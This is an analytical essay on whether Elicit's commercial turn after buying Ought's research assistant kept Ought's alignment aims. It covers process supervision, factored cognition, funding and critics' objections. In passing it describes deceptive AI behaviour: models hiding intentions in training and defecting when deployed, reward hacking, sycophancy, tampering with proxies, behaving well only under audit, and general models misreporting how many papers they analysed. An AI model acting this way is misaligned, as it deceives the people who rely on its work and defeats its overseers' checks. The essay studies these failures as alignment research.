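# Whether Elicit's commercial turn preserved Ought's alignment aims

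## Ought's alignment aims and the sale to Elicit

Ought was a non-profit research lab working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. From 2021 its main project was Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models (AI systems that read and write text) to search scientific papers and extract evidence from them. In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of Ought's staff moved there. The company is backed by venture capital and describes itself as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. People disagree about whether it still serves Ought's alignment aims, and the question is hard to settle partly because Ought had more than one aim.

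Ought wanted to demonstrate that strong reasoning can come from steps that people can check, and it wanted AI laboratories and other companies to adopt that design. It also wanted people to make better decisions, about AI in particular and about other high-stakes matters. In a 2022 summary of its plans, Ought wrote that it would succeed if Elicit radically increased the amount of good reasoning in the world and if Elicit's design added to the common understanding of how to build advanced AI safely. That August, while answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought's James Brady wrote that Elicit should be an "existence proof" of a better way to do certain complex tasks, and that others should take up the approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".

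A company can serve one of these aims and fail another. Elicit could help a drug company weigh evidence well even if no AI laboratory copies its design. It could also win customers by abandoning that design, if another kind of system gave better answers.

### Supervising outcomes and supervising process

Outcome supervision means training or judging an AI system by its final result, while process supervision means doing so by the steps it takes. Ought wanted process supervision for both training and judging, which have different consequences for safety. A developer who rewards good steps during training shapes what the system becomes, whereas a user who reads through a finished system's steps learns whether to trust an answer but doesn't change the system.

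In its 2022 essay on the subject, Ought used MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of outcome supervision in training. MuZero has one neural network that encodes the position on the board, one that predicts how a move will change it, and one that estimates who is winning and which moves come next. Training adjusts all three together so that the program wins more often, and nothing forces any one of them to hold something a person could interpret. An engineer might therefore be wrong to treat the network that predicts moves' effects as a readable model of the game. Ought's example of the opposite case was the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers could not launch a thousand telescopes and keep the design that worked best. They trusted it because they understood each module and the deployment plan.

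To get that kind of trust in an AI system, a developer has to split a hard question into small, self-contained tasks and combine the answers. Ought called this factored cognition. Brady worked through an example that matters to anyone who reads medical research: "Was this a double-blind study?" In such a study neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. An end-to-end system, one that its developers optimize as a whole on its final output without fixing any intermediate steps, would take in the paper and return yes or no. Brady divided the question instead:

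- Could the participants tell which treatment they had?
  - Did the trial have a placebo, a dummy treatment? To find out, the system picks the paragraphs that bear on placebos, then takes each one alone and looks for a placebo in it.
  - Did participants know whether they were in the placebo group?
- Could the researchers tell?

At the lowest level, a small model answers one nearly factual question about one paragraph. Brady expected it to return a confidence level and the phrases that support its answer. The system then passes the answers back up the tree and combines them. For example, it concludes that a study was double-blind if there was a placebo and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had it. A reader who doubts the result can follow the tree down to the paragraph where the system went wrong.

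*Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a paper from Ought's staff, describes a similar case with a stranger answer. The question is whether a study on drowning used a placebo, and the answer is yes, a video about dog bites. An end-to-end system gives the reader only that answer, which looks like a mistake. The decomposed system gives the same answer but also lets the reader see why it is plausible. It first finds five paragraphs about the trial's arms (the groups that received different treatments), then extracts two arms, a drowning video and a dog-bite video, and classifies the dog-bite video as the placebo.

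These are easy cases, since papers on trials usually state such things in the text, and critics doubt that harder questions can be divided as neatly. Ought expected most real systems to fall between the extremes. For example, WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, followed a recognisable sequence of steps but learned its search queries from people's ratings of its final answers. Ought also conceded that every neural network is outcome-supervised on the inside. A decomposed system still consists of black boxes, but they are smaller and people can inspect what passes between them.

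### Ought's argument in 2022

The essay's case for process supervision in training begins with tasks that have no usable outcomes. A developer can measure within minutes whether a video keeps someone watching, but can't wait thirty years to learn whether a policy on vaccines or AI was wise. If training needs outcomes, AI will improve faster at holding attention and persuading people than at long-range forecasting, policy or alignment research. A developer who can break a long task into short ones can train a system on human demonstrations and feedback for each, without waiting for the long task's outcome.

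Ought's argument about safety starts from the same shortage of good measures. Developers cannot turn a goal such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them" into a measure, so they train on a proxy that does not fully distinguish good results from results that only seem good. This does little harm with weak systems, but more capable systems optimize the proxy more strongly. Ought argued that if tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions raises the proxy more easily than doing the job, systems will eventually do that instead. *Iterated Decomposition* mentions an extreme form, in which a model behaves as intended throughout training, hides its intentions and capabilities, and defects once deployed.

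Under process supervision, each component has a role that people understand and succeeds by filling it, so there is no overall score to game. Ought did not think it could eliminate end-to-end training. In the forum discussion, Ought's staff called end-to-end training machine learning's "magic juice" and claimed only that using less of it would help.

Ought thought either design might win because both are attractors, meaning that developers who settle on one find it hard to leave. Anyone with a modular system can make it more end-to-end by tuning all the parts together to improve a chosen metric. The parts then lose their original meanings, nobody can inspect them separately, and going back reduces performance. Ought's explanation for process-based systems was more speculative. One component would propose changes and give reasons, and another would evaluate them, rejecting any change that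 raised a score but made the system harder to understand. Ought admitted that this attractor looked much narrower. It works only inside a single system, and it assumes a fairly sharp line between components that make sense on their own and components that do not.

As of 2022, Ought considered process-based systems to be ahead, because most software used little machine learning, and only for small, separate tasks such as ranking search results. But precedent favored end-to-end systems, which had replaced structured ones in computer vision and language processing and far outperformed them on standard tests. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that their taste in research favored outcomes too.

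Ought expected that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would want process supervision for the most important uses. They could switch to it only if somebody had already made it work well enough, so Ought considered developing it urgent.

Nearly everything in this argument depends on checkable systems being competitive. A checkable system that performs far worse is no use in an emergency, and no laboratory would copy it before one. This is a good reason to build a product and see whether people choose it, but doing so also exposes the research to commercial pressure, as Ought's staff acknowledged. In the forum discussion they wrote that the best fix for some product problems might be a bigger model, which would teach them nothing about alignment, and that they would probably find it harder to make good choices "if we were a for-profit". In the 2022 summary Ought reassured a reader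 that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to succeed commercially and would pursue success only as far as it furthered "aligned reasoning".

### The sale

Thirteen months after the forum discussion, Elicit belonged to a for-profit company. Ought's board announced that Ought had sold its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. Three directors, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided to sell. According to the announcement, none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company, non-profit lawyers advised them, and they had an independent valuation of the property. Their reasons were that the company could raise money and grow in a way that Ought could not, and that the shares Ought received made the sale prudent for its finances.

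Ought's tax return for the year to February 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows how the board gained this power. Until May 2023 Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, was the organisation's sole member, so he alone could elect directors and cast the member's vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. That month an amendment to the bylaws gave those rights to the board, and Cotton-Barratt joined the board. Evans took over as chief executive in August. The transfer probably began before the public heard of it, since Gleanmark's *ELICIT Trademark*, a page of trademark data, lists an assignment of the Elicit name on 28 June.

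Stuhlmüller, who went on to run the buyer, gave up his vote before the sale, which is evidence that the sale was fair. The directors had ties to the project, though. Evans and Christiano appear as board members in the earliest filing on ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, for the year to February 2018, and Ought's essay thanks both of them. Christiano had also given Ought money, according to *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Open Philanthropy's page on its $525,000 grant. So people who knew the alignment argument as insiders judged that a company was the best way to pursue it. Their judgment is some evidence in the sale's favour, but it reflects only what they expected in 2023.

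It is harder to establish what Ought received, because the announcement gives neither the valuation nor the size of Ought's stake. The $1,959,355 in assets on Ought's February 2024 balance sheet consists entirely of cash, prepaid expenses, equipment and a few thousand dollars of intangible assets, with no value recorded for the Elicit shares. Net assets fell by $3.75 million over the year, but $3.5 million of that was the reversal of a contribution Ought had recorded the year before, so the sale does not explain the fall.

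The mission changed less than the ownership. Ought's mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think" in 2018 and to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning" in 2022. When Elicit became a company, it announced that its mission, like Ought's, was to "scale up good reasoning using machine learning, starting with researchers". Ought's tax return contains nearly the same phrase. By October 2026, Elicit's home page was titled "AI for research & decision-making".

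All of this fits the aim of better decisions. The other two aims are less evident. Ought's criteria for success in 2022 included the process supervision design itself and what it could teach about safe AI. Elicit retains the underlying concern in its longer, undated mission statement, where it warns that it is easier to train AI to produce work that looks good than work that is well reasoned. But it does not propose process supervision, or any other design, as the remedy.

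### Money since the sale

Elicit began with $9 million of seed funding in a round led by the venture fund Fifty Years. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among the individual investors. At the time, Elicit reported that more than 200,000 researchers used the product each month. In February 2025 it announced a $22 million Series A at a valuation of $100 million, led by Spark Capital and Footwork, and reported more than 400,000 monthly users. The two rounds total $31 million. Ought's revenue in its best year before the sale, the year to February 2023, was about $5 million, nearly all of it donations.

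The Series A announcement also states the aim of better decisions most plainly. The company wrote that AI could reshape the world economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lack the tools to gather evidence and reason through the change. It promised to expand beyond academic research and bring the "transparency and systematicity" of its literature reviews to decisions in other industries. This promise covers work that users can check, but doesn't address how the underlying models are trained.

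Ought's board had expected minimal operations for a few years, and wrote that Ought might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc* still lists it as a tax-exempt charity, with data for fiscal year 2025, but uses an old description in which Ought is still building Elicit. A summary on Siviq puts Ought's 2025 income at $8,142,066, almost four times its revenue in the year of the sale, but does not give the source. The money could have come from a large donation or a sale of Elicit shares, neither of which would amount to profits from the company or to new research. It is therefore unclear whether Ought has resumed work.

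### What the legal form requires

Elicit's *Terms of Service for Authorized Users* (2025) gives the company's full name as Elicit Research, PBC. The directors' duties depend on the state of incorporation, which neither the terms nor the funding announcements identify. The terms apply California law to disputes with users, but a company can choose a state's law for its contracts without incorporating there.

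In Delaware, where many venture-backed companies incorporate, the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific benefit in the charter. The statute does not rank them. A decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a private company those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. The company must report to its shareholders on the benefit every two years but need not publish the report. California's nearest equivalent, the benefit corporation, must post a report on its website every year. By default, members of the public cannot sue in either state.

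The wording of the benefit in Elicit's charter would matter more than the state of incorporation. If the charter commits the company to good reasoning in general, its directors could honour that with an end-to-end system that reasons well. Only a clause about checkable steps or alignment would require them to pursue the aims of demonstration and adoption. The company's funding announcements do not quote the charter or mention a benefit report, and a mission statement on a website does not bind directors as a charter does. If Elicit is a Delaware company, the shareholder with the strongest motive to enforce the benefit may be Ought, which could sue alone only if its undisclosed stake is at least 2 percent.

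## The founders' case that the company serves alignment

In October 2023, the month after the sale, Elicit published a statement claiming two contributions to AI safety. The first was improving epistemics, meaning how well people and institutions form true beliefs and judge evidence. Elicit expected AI to speed up change and make some information less trustworthy, so people facing important decisions would need more help. It wanted to support technical alignment research and AI policy, and to help "people behave more wisely in general". The second was process supervision, which would keep the tool from adding to the risk. Elicit promised to build on its team's earlier work on factored cognition.

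Elicit also described how its product would change the industry. Its users would learn that they can demand transparency and control from AI products. Other companies would learn how to meet that demand and why too much focus on outcomes is dangerous, and the laboratories that train the underlying models would support both groups. Elicit didn't think demonstrations would be enough, but it bet that combining them with regulation, self-regulation and argument would lead to a future "where process-based systems dominate". This commits the company to all three of Ought's aims.

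### The alignment windfall argument

In February 2024 Elicit published an argument for why companies might adopt safer designs without anyone forcing them to. It defined an alignment tax as a safety measure that a company expects to lose money on over the next 3 to 12 months. An alignment windfall is a measure that the company expects both to help align transformative AI and to raise profits over the same period. The argument has five steps:

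1. Start-ups search for the most efficient way to make money. Competition in AI is so intense that they will treat an alignment tax as waste and cut it.
2. They can choose only among options they know about. Most plan a month or two ahead, and companies keep profitable discoveries secret, so a windfall can go unused.
3. Anyone who finds a windfall and publicises it can therefore change what companies do without asking them to sacrifice anything.
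4. Factored cognition is a windfall. Researchers stake their reputations on the claims they make, so an answer that merely sounds plausible is no good to them. They will pay for a tool that earns their trust by working systematically and openly, which makes trustworthiness the product.
5. Other companies will see Elicit succeed and copy its design out of self-interest.

The first two steps are plausible, but the second makes the fifth harder to believe. If Elicit learns how to make factored cognition profitable, it has the same reason as any other company to keep the details secret. For the fifth step to work, Elicit would have to publicise more than the general idea.

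Another difficulty is that a safety measure can spread because it is profitable and still not solve the problem for more capable systems. One of Elicit's own examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. This is expensive but gives companies a model they can sell. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer tester who later interviewed Elicit's founders, tried an early GPT-4 without the full training and found it amoral. It suggested targeted assassination to slow down AI. Most developers now use the technique, as the windfall argument would predict. But eleven months later, Elicit complained in *Against RL* that current training methods, including this one, suffer from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer intended).

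It is also unclear how much accuracy matters to the researchers who pay for Elicit. In user studies collected by the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a guide to research on AI search tools, people said Elicit was fast and easy to use but worried about the accuracy of the abstracts it generated. Other studies in the wiki found its data extraction imperfect enough that people should still check it. Elicit can evidently sell a tool that is not yet fully trustworthy.

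### From accurate citations to safer AI

Even if researchers do pay for accuracy, demand for citations alone gives nobody a reason to adopt process supervision. A citation lets researchers check a claim against a paper, but this checks the output, and a developer can add citations to an end-to-end system too. Jungwon Byun, who founded Elicit with Stuhlmüller, acknowledged in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that general-purpose models will cite sources if users push them, though the models sometimes invent the sources.

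The founders' case is stronger where the output cannot show whether the work was done properly. Stuhlmüller's example was checking whether any paper refutes a given claim. If none does, the only evidence for that answer is the search itself. He also described an informal experiment in which his team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. By his account, the general-purpose models produced an analysis, and his team learned only by asking that the models had not analysed 100 papers. He blamed training that rewards outputs and ignores process. Elicit's research agent, an AI system that plans and carries out long research tasks, writes a small program that applies each step to every paper.

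This anecdote about competitors comes from someone selling an alternative. Still, it describes a small version of the failure Ought feared, which was work that looks good but isn't. A toxicologist has an ordinary commercial reason to want that fixed, which gives the windfall argument some support.

But the toxicologist is buying a way to check a finished system. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that Elicit was not trying to train a foundation model, the kind of large general model its product runs on, or to train an existing one further in this sort of reasoning. It does some fine-tuning, mostly for efficiency. He also explained why checks that work on a finished model may fail as training signals. Finding that a company strategy contradicts an earlier claim is useful, even if the check misses other errors. But a model rewarded for passing the same check will optimize hard against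 it, and could learn to write strategies that are consistent but bad. So checking could become a profitable market while laboratories continue to train for outcomes.

*Against RL*, from January 2025, contains the founders' most direct proposal for changing how AI learns. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Elicit called it "at worst an incredibly unsafe dead end" for superintelligent systems, because it learns little from each example, pushes models towards reasoning that people can't read, and leads to reward hacking by default. Elicit contrasted this with how a person learns from a product feature that fails. Users may never have wanted it, or it may have run more slowly than in testing, and the person can rule out bad design if earlier tests already did. Elicit wanted AI to reflect on evidence in this way and called it System 2 learning, after the psychologists'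 term for slow, deliberate thought. One way to do this is to leave the model unchanged and have the system around it store what it learns where people can inspect it.

By June 2026 Elicit was working on something similar, which Stuhlmüller called world models. These are explicit records, such as a diagram of how a cancer treatment acts in the body or a spreadsheet of forecasts, that AI models update as they read. A user could ask what would happen under a different treatment and get an answer consistent with the rest of the record. If a very capable system kept most of what it learned in this form, Elicit's product research would bear directly on alignment. Stuhlmüller said Elicit had not solved the problem. By Elicit's standard in *Against RL*, the approach also has to turn more computing power into better answers, or nobody will use it for the most capable systems.

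### The turn towards human reasoning

Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* is based on a talk Stuhlmüller gave in October 2025 at The Curve, an AI conference. He imagined asking an AI system what would happen if California tried to secede and getting a set of forecasts whose intermediate steps he could inspect. He also imagined a social network that showed how reliable each person was, based on hundreds of checked claims. He wanted people's ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than their ability to act on it and disrupt it. He thought there might be little time for this, since superintelligence could arrive only 6 to 12 months after AI began doing AI research. He stressed that people could build many of these tools with existing AI.

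Stuhlmüller said that helping with adoption might be the most important thing his listeners could do. In 2023 Elicit had wanted companies and laboratories to adopt process-based systems, but in the talk adoption mostly meant getting people to use better tools for reasoning. Laboratories were expected to respond to public tests, such as whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI or whether a model abandons a forecast at the first objection. He still warned that training on easily measured results could have side effects, and Elicit's prototype let users see how it had reached an answer. The emphasis had shifted from how developers build AI to what people can do with it.

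Andreas Stuhlmüller's Foresight Institute profile has the same emphasis. He says that Ought explored factored cognition and process supervision, and that Elicit helps life scientists synthesize evidence for high-stakes decisions.

He had also become less sure of the technical bet. In June 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he and his colleagues had once been "young and naive" in thinking it better to know that an answer was correct for the right reasons. He thought the justification had largely held up, but whether the solution was to check outputs or process was "still open". That view is reasonable after several years of rapid progress in AI, but it means the founders' case now rests more on the aim of better decisions.

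### The plan to start with drug companies

In an April 2026 investor update, excerpted in Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), the founders explained how they would pursue that aim. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify. For example, a model looking for security flaws in software can test whether a suspected flaw is real. AI improves more slowly at hard-to-verify tasks, such as planning or judging a body of evidence, and Elicit thought society would need help with those tasks to manage the arrival of powerful AI. It therefore planned to make them easier to verify by breaking them up, tracing claims to their sources, checking answers against each other and stating probabilities explicitly. Process supervision is one of several techniques it lists.

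Elicit chose to start with health economics, the part of a drug company that estimates whether a drug is worth its cost. Analysts combine published studies, economic models, indirect comparisons with other treatments, and data from insurance claims and health records. Nobody can quickly check the result, and companies will pay well for it. By April Elicit had agreements with about 30 percent of the 20 largest drug companies, and by June Labenz said the number was seven.

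The choice fits Ought's original argument well, since many tasks in drug development have outcomes that take years to appear. Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D* points out that a wrong biological target can look right until a mid-stage trial fails, three to five years and several hundred million dollars later. Until then, a company can judge its decision to pursue the target only by the process behind it.

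But an admission in the same update weakens the windfall argument. Hard-to-verify work is hard to sell, because organisations like to buy things with "clean measurable payoffs". If a buyer can't tell good reasoning from bad, a competitor can win with work that only looks good. Elicit had heard from people in the industry that senior managers at drug companies love AI, but that not all of them are good at checking whether its advice is sound.

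Elicit admitted to three weaknesses in health economics. One is that much of the work is persuasion, since a drug company has to convince authorities that its product is worth buying. Oxford PharmaGenesis, a customer Elicit describes, is a communications consultancy that advises eight of the ten largest drug companies. It used Elicit to investigate 40 research questions across 500 papers in under a week. Such work may well be accurate, and citations make a misleading claim easier to catch, but the drug company still chooses what to present. Elicit proposes to help regulators as well, so that both sides compete to reason better. If only drug companies buy the tool, it will help them argue for their products more than it helps authorities test those arguments.

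Health economics is also not central to managing AI, apart from some help against biological threats. In *How AI will change Pharma R&D*, Elicit argues that drug companies may one day face a pathogen designed with AI. It cites expert estimates that foreseeable AI capabilities could raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from about 0.3 percent to about 1.5 percent. The US vaccine programme for COVID-19 took 210 days from launch to the first emergency authorisation, even with fifteen years of earlier research, and a designed pathogen might require a much faster response. Better reasoning in early drug research could help with that, but better estimates of a drug's value for money would do little. Elicit's customers are somewhat better suited to this purpose than the update suggests. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that the largest concentration of Elicit's life sciences work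 was in early-stage research.

The remaining weakness is that health economics has clinical trials and patient records to draw on, while the hardest questions about geopolitics, AI governance and alignment do not. Elicit thought having such data was probably an advantage for now, because it makes the problem more tractable, but it is unclear how much of the method will carry over to those harder questions. Company strategy has no trials either, and Stuhlmüller said that models with access to his email and messages were still "surprisingly useless" for planning Elicit's. He thought checking a plan for contradictions was fairly tractable, but reducing the whole plan to parts that someone could verify was much harder. Byun did break down an important hiring decision, gathering evidence on about 20 questions about the candidate before reaching an overall view. Byun used Claude for this because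 Elicit did not yet support hiring decisions.

### Policy, government and the time available

The Elicit update took about 2030 as the median forecast for parity in AI research, the point at which leading laboratories would rather fire all their human researchers than all their AIs. That gave the company roughly four years to succeed in health economics, expand into other fields, and gain access to governments and AI companies.

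In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a very similar milestone would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused most of the speed-up. Eli Lifland's change of mind is notable because in April Elicit had described him as less bullish than the forecasters behind its 2030 date. Other forecasters may still expect a later date, but if he and his colleagues are right, Elicit has about a year left for a plan it designed to take four.

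Elicit had allowed for the possibility that time would be short. It planned to automate its own work until it could act like a company with 10 or 100 times as many people. In June, Stuhlmüller said that a largely automatic system was completing 30 to 50 software changes a week. Elicit also intended to start building relationships in policy and government earlier than felt natural, because AI can't do much to speed up that process.

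There is less public evidence of the expansion into government. Elicit's *AI for policy research*, a sales page, offers example questions on rent control, electoral systems and AI's effect on employment, but none on AI safety or the governance of AI. In December 2026 the menu on Elicit's website listed pharma, academia, medtech and consumer goods as industries. Elicit's posts between May and November were mostly about product features, search tests and the life sciences. Governments and AI-safety organisations may use Elicit without either side advertising it, but this evidence suggests that they were not yet a main part of the business.

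The clearest sign of government use comes from Britain. *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025), from the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing, which does research for health policymakers, reported that some government and health bodies already used Elicit, but that its reliability and accuracy were still unknown. The unit and two partner organisations planned to test Elicit on real policy questions, then use it to repeat a 2025 review of ways to promote physical activity among older, disadvantaged people. Ought hoped to improve public decisions of this kind, though they have little to do with AI. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that the decisions governments and big AI projects make as AI transforms everything will matter most, and that the big decisions "are still coming up".

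Labenz, who hosts that podcast, said that very few for-profit teams had been "as consistent and disciplined in pursuit of their mission", and he praised how the founders balanced it against running a business. He disclosed no stake in Elicit. The episode's sponsors were Mercury, a financial technology company, and Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, supplies models that Elicit has used. The show's network belongs to a16z, a venture capital firm that led neither of Elicit's funding rounds. None of this is a strong reason to distrust him, but he based his judgement largely on conversations with the founders and did not audit the company. The mission he praised, improving reasoning for high-stakes decisions, covers both drug pricing and AI governance. His praise is therefore better evidence that Elicit still aims to improve decisions than that it is changing how laboratories build AI.

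## Objections from alignment commentators

A critic of Elicit could argue that the company has drifted from Ought's aims, or that those aims were never a sound route to alignment. If Ought's plan was unsound, even a company that followed it would do little to make AI safer. Outside commentators have written much more about the plan than about the company, mostly before the sale in September 2023. Few independent assessments of Elicit as an alignment project have appeared since. The older arguments apply to the company only where it still relies on the ideas that critics disputed.

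### Dividing hard problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at factored cognition (splitting a hard question into small, self-contained tasks) and that AI systems imitating people would be bad at it too. He had in mind a scheme he called an infinite bureaucracy, in which a person with little time to solve a problem can hand parts of it to assistants, who can hand smaller parts to their own assistants, and so on without limit. He wrote that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but that their organisations still work badly because it is hard to coordinate people and to define where one person's task ends and the next begins. He presented this as a harsh statement of his intuitions, not his considered view.

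An engineer in the discussion that followed gave the example of designing a device. Ten people can design a better one than any of them could alone, but only if they constantly explain things to each other. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the software, which someone who has seen only the laser task will never think of.

Wentworth's main evidence was everyday experience of companies. He guessed that anyone who had worked for a while at a company with more than a dozen people would know how badly people divide intellectual work. He also cited an experiment that Ought ran from September to November 2018, whose result he thought matched that experience. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematical insight and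 code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, people working alone would have solved 32 problems in 48 hours.

In the longest chain, 41 players failed to fix one faulty line of code because ten minutes each was too short to understand the program and find the error. But on another problem, the players built on each other's work and got the right answer in three turns. One player recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In a few cases, the player spent all ten minutes reading.

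Another participant had told Wentworth a bleaker story, in which people kept repeating work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might have learned better strategies with practice. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment wasn't particularly informative about factored cognition, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures.

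The relay also differed from the arrangement Ought cared about most, a tree of separate questions in which people see only their own part. Ought tested trees in 2019, using software called Mosaic. Wentworth recalled hearing that summer about an upcoming Ought experiment, which cannot have been the relay. In a related experiment, reported in January 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews while seeing only one step of each. They caught some invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step. But in 2022, Ought called the findings of its early experiments brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task. These experiments gave factored cognition little support, though they were too limited to refute it.

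Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave Wentworth the most detailed reply. Before anyone had played the relay game, Shah had predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him. So the result gave him little reason to change his mind. He thought AI systems would have three advantages over a human bureaucracy:

- An AI system built to do a task would not have a person's other ambitions, and identical copies would have less reason for office politics.
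- Developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to train each new employee.
- The number of copies could be enormous. If each agent can ask two subquestions, and developers repeatedly train a new agent to imitate the whole group, a hundred rounds approximate a bureaucracy of 2<sup>100</sup> agents.

Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation but said that, if so much depended on it, researchers should be testing it on people now, and he credited Ought with doing roughly that. He saw no reason to expect size to help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also did not think good intentions would be enough. If an assistant far down the tree ignores its question and sends up an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top, others will pass it on whether or not it is true, and a very large tree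 will produce many such messages.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether organisations fail because their members want different things. Wei Dai, who was sceptical of the scheme, pointed out that economists' models of inefficiency generally assume conflicting interests. Another commenter offered a counterexample from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed to pay the house a dollar for each small unit of infection risk they took. The price helped because nobody could easily tell how much a restriction burdened someone else. An AI system made of many copies might have the same trouble if each copy has access to only its own part of the problem.

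Some of these commentators had ties to Ought. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, thanks Shah and Paul Christiano, whose ideas inspired much of the work. Wentworth reported that by 2022 Christiano had largely moved on to more foundational research. In 2023, Christiano and Ought's two other directors approved the sale.

EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* reports that GPT-3, a model from 2020, solved 66 percent of the simplest nested arithmetic problems when it worked in steps and 15 percent when it answered directly. With two more levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17 percent and under 2 percent. Working in steps helped at every depth, but a single mistake at any step made the answer wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes per step, so this difficulty has probably shrunk more than the one Wentworth raised, which is that some problems have no good steps.

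Wentworth agreed that some work, such as a production line, divides well. He objected that alignment would require people to divide nearly every problem they met, including its subproblems. A literature review is closer to a production line, because the same questions apply to every paper, so Elicit could do such reviews very well without answering his objection. Company strategy or AI policy would be a better test, and the founders say they have not yet worked out how to break a whole strategy into parts that someone could verify.

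### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Even if people can divide a problem, the system that solves it may not be safe. In Ought's 2022 question session, the software developer Yonatan Cale worried that the small models inside a decomposed system might be misaligned, and that the system as a whole could become very effective at pursuing something its users did not intend. He also asked why Ought, if it had a way to align a small black box, would not use it on a large one.

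Andreas Stuhlmüller answered that small models are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that researchers can more easily understand what happens inside them. Narrow tasks also help, because a developer can collect plenty of feedback on, for example, whether a model finds placebos in paragraphs, and can search for cases where it fails. Ought called the approach "interpretability-by-construction", meaning that developers build a large system from parts they already understand.

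This answers the question about black boxes well, but only if the parts stay small. Elicit's product now runs on large general models that other companies train. Dividing the work still lets users inspect what passes between steps, and narrow tasks are still easier to test, but Elicit can no longer rely on the models being too limited for much to be hidden inside them. Cale's worry about the whole system is also harder to dismiss, since every part could do its job while the plan connecting them serves the wrong goal. One reader of Ought's 2022 essay doubted that complicated modular systems are easier to understand. He thought he could often predict the failures of a system trained for a known outcome better than those of thousands of lines of human-written code.

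Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), examined a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which had funded Ought. In Karnofsky's version, an AI system thinks in isolation, perhaps for hours, and then proposes one step, such as sending an email. A person audits some of the proposals and scores how good each one looks before the system carries it out. The system then starts thinking about the next step. Developers train it on the scores, but never on what happened as a result of its steps.

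In January 2025 Byrnes added a note that people now also call this idea MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training rewards each step only for the approval it earns, though the overseer can consider where the step might lead when giving that approval. Byrnes added the name to the article's title that September. He did not report a change in his verdict in either update.

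Byrnes thought the method solved one real problem. If a system happens to gain money or influence while doing its job, and this improves the result, training on results would reward it for gaining more, but training on approval would not, as long as the isolation holds. However, a system clever enough to plan well inside its isolated sessions could still develop goals of its own. It might behave well under audit and pursue those goals when it could succeed. Byrnes thought developers would need some way to shape the system's motives directly, and he did not see how supervising its steps would make that easier.

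He also expected the method to make very capable systems much less useful. An AI system designing an aeroplane might propose to ask a supplier how it tempers the steel in its bolts. That might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from many similar questions that would achieve nothing. Unless the auditor can recognise the useful question, the system has no reason to prefer it. The same problem would rule out moves like a famous one by the Go program AlphaGo, which worked for reasons that human experts could not see.

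Byrnes explicitly set aside Stuhlmüller and Byun's version, which he took to rely mainly on limiting how much a black box does between visible steps. But he also remarked that if each step involved only a little hidden thinking, he would stop worrying that the system might turn on its users and would instead doubt that it could do much useful work. This is a more serious problem for Ought's plan than anything in his analysis of Karnofsky's, because it suggests that the limit that makes the system safe would also make it less capable.

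Byrnes qualified this conclusion heavily. He thought that supervising process might be no disadvantage for the AI systems of the time, and might even be an advantage, which fits Elicit's experience that customers will pay for visible steps. He was pessimistic about future systems that learn by reinforcement in a roughly brain-like way, and said that readers who expected a different kind of system might reasonably disagree. He also worried that his objections had good answers he had not found.

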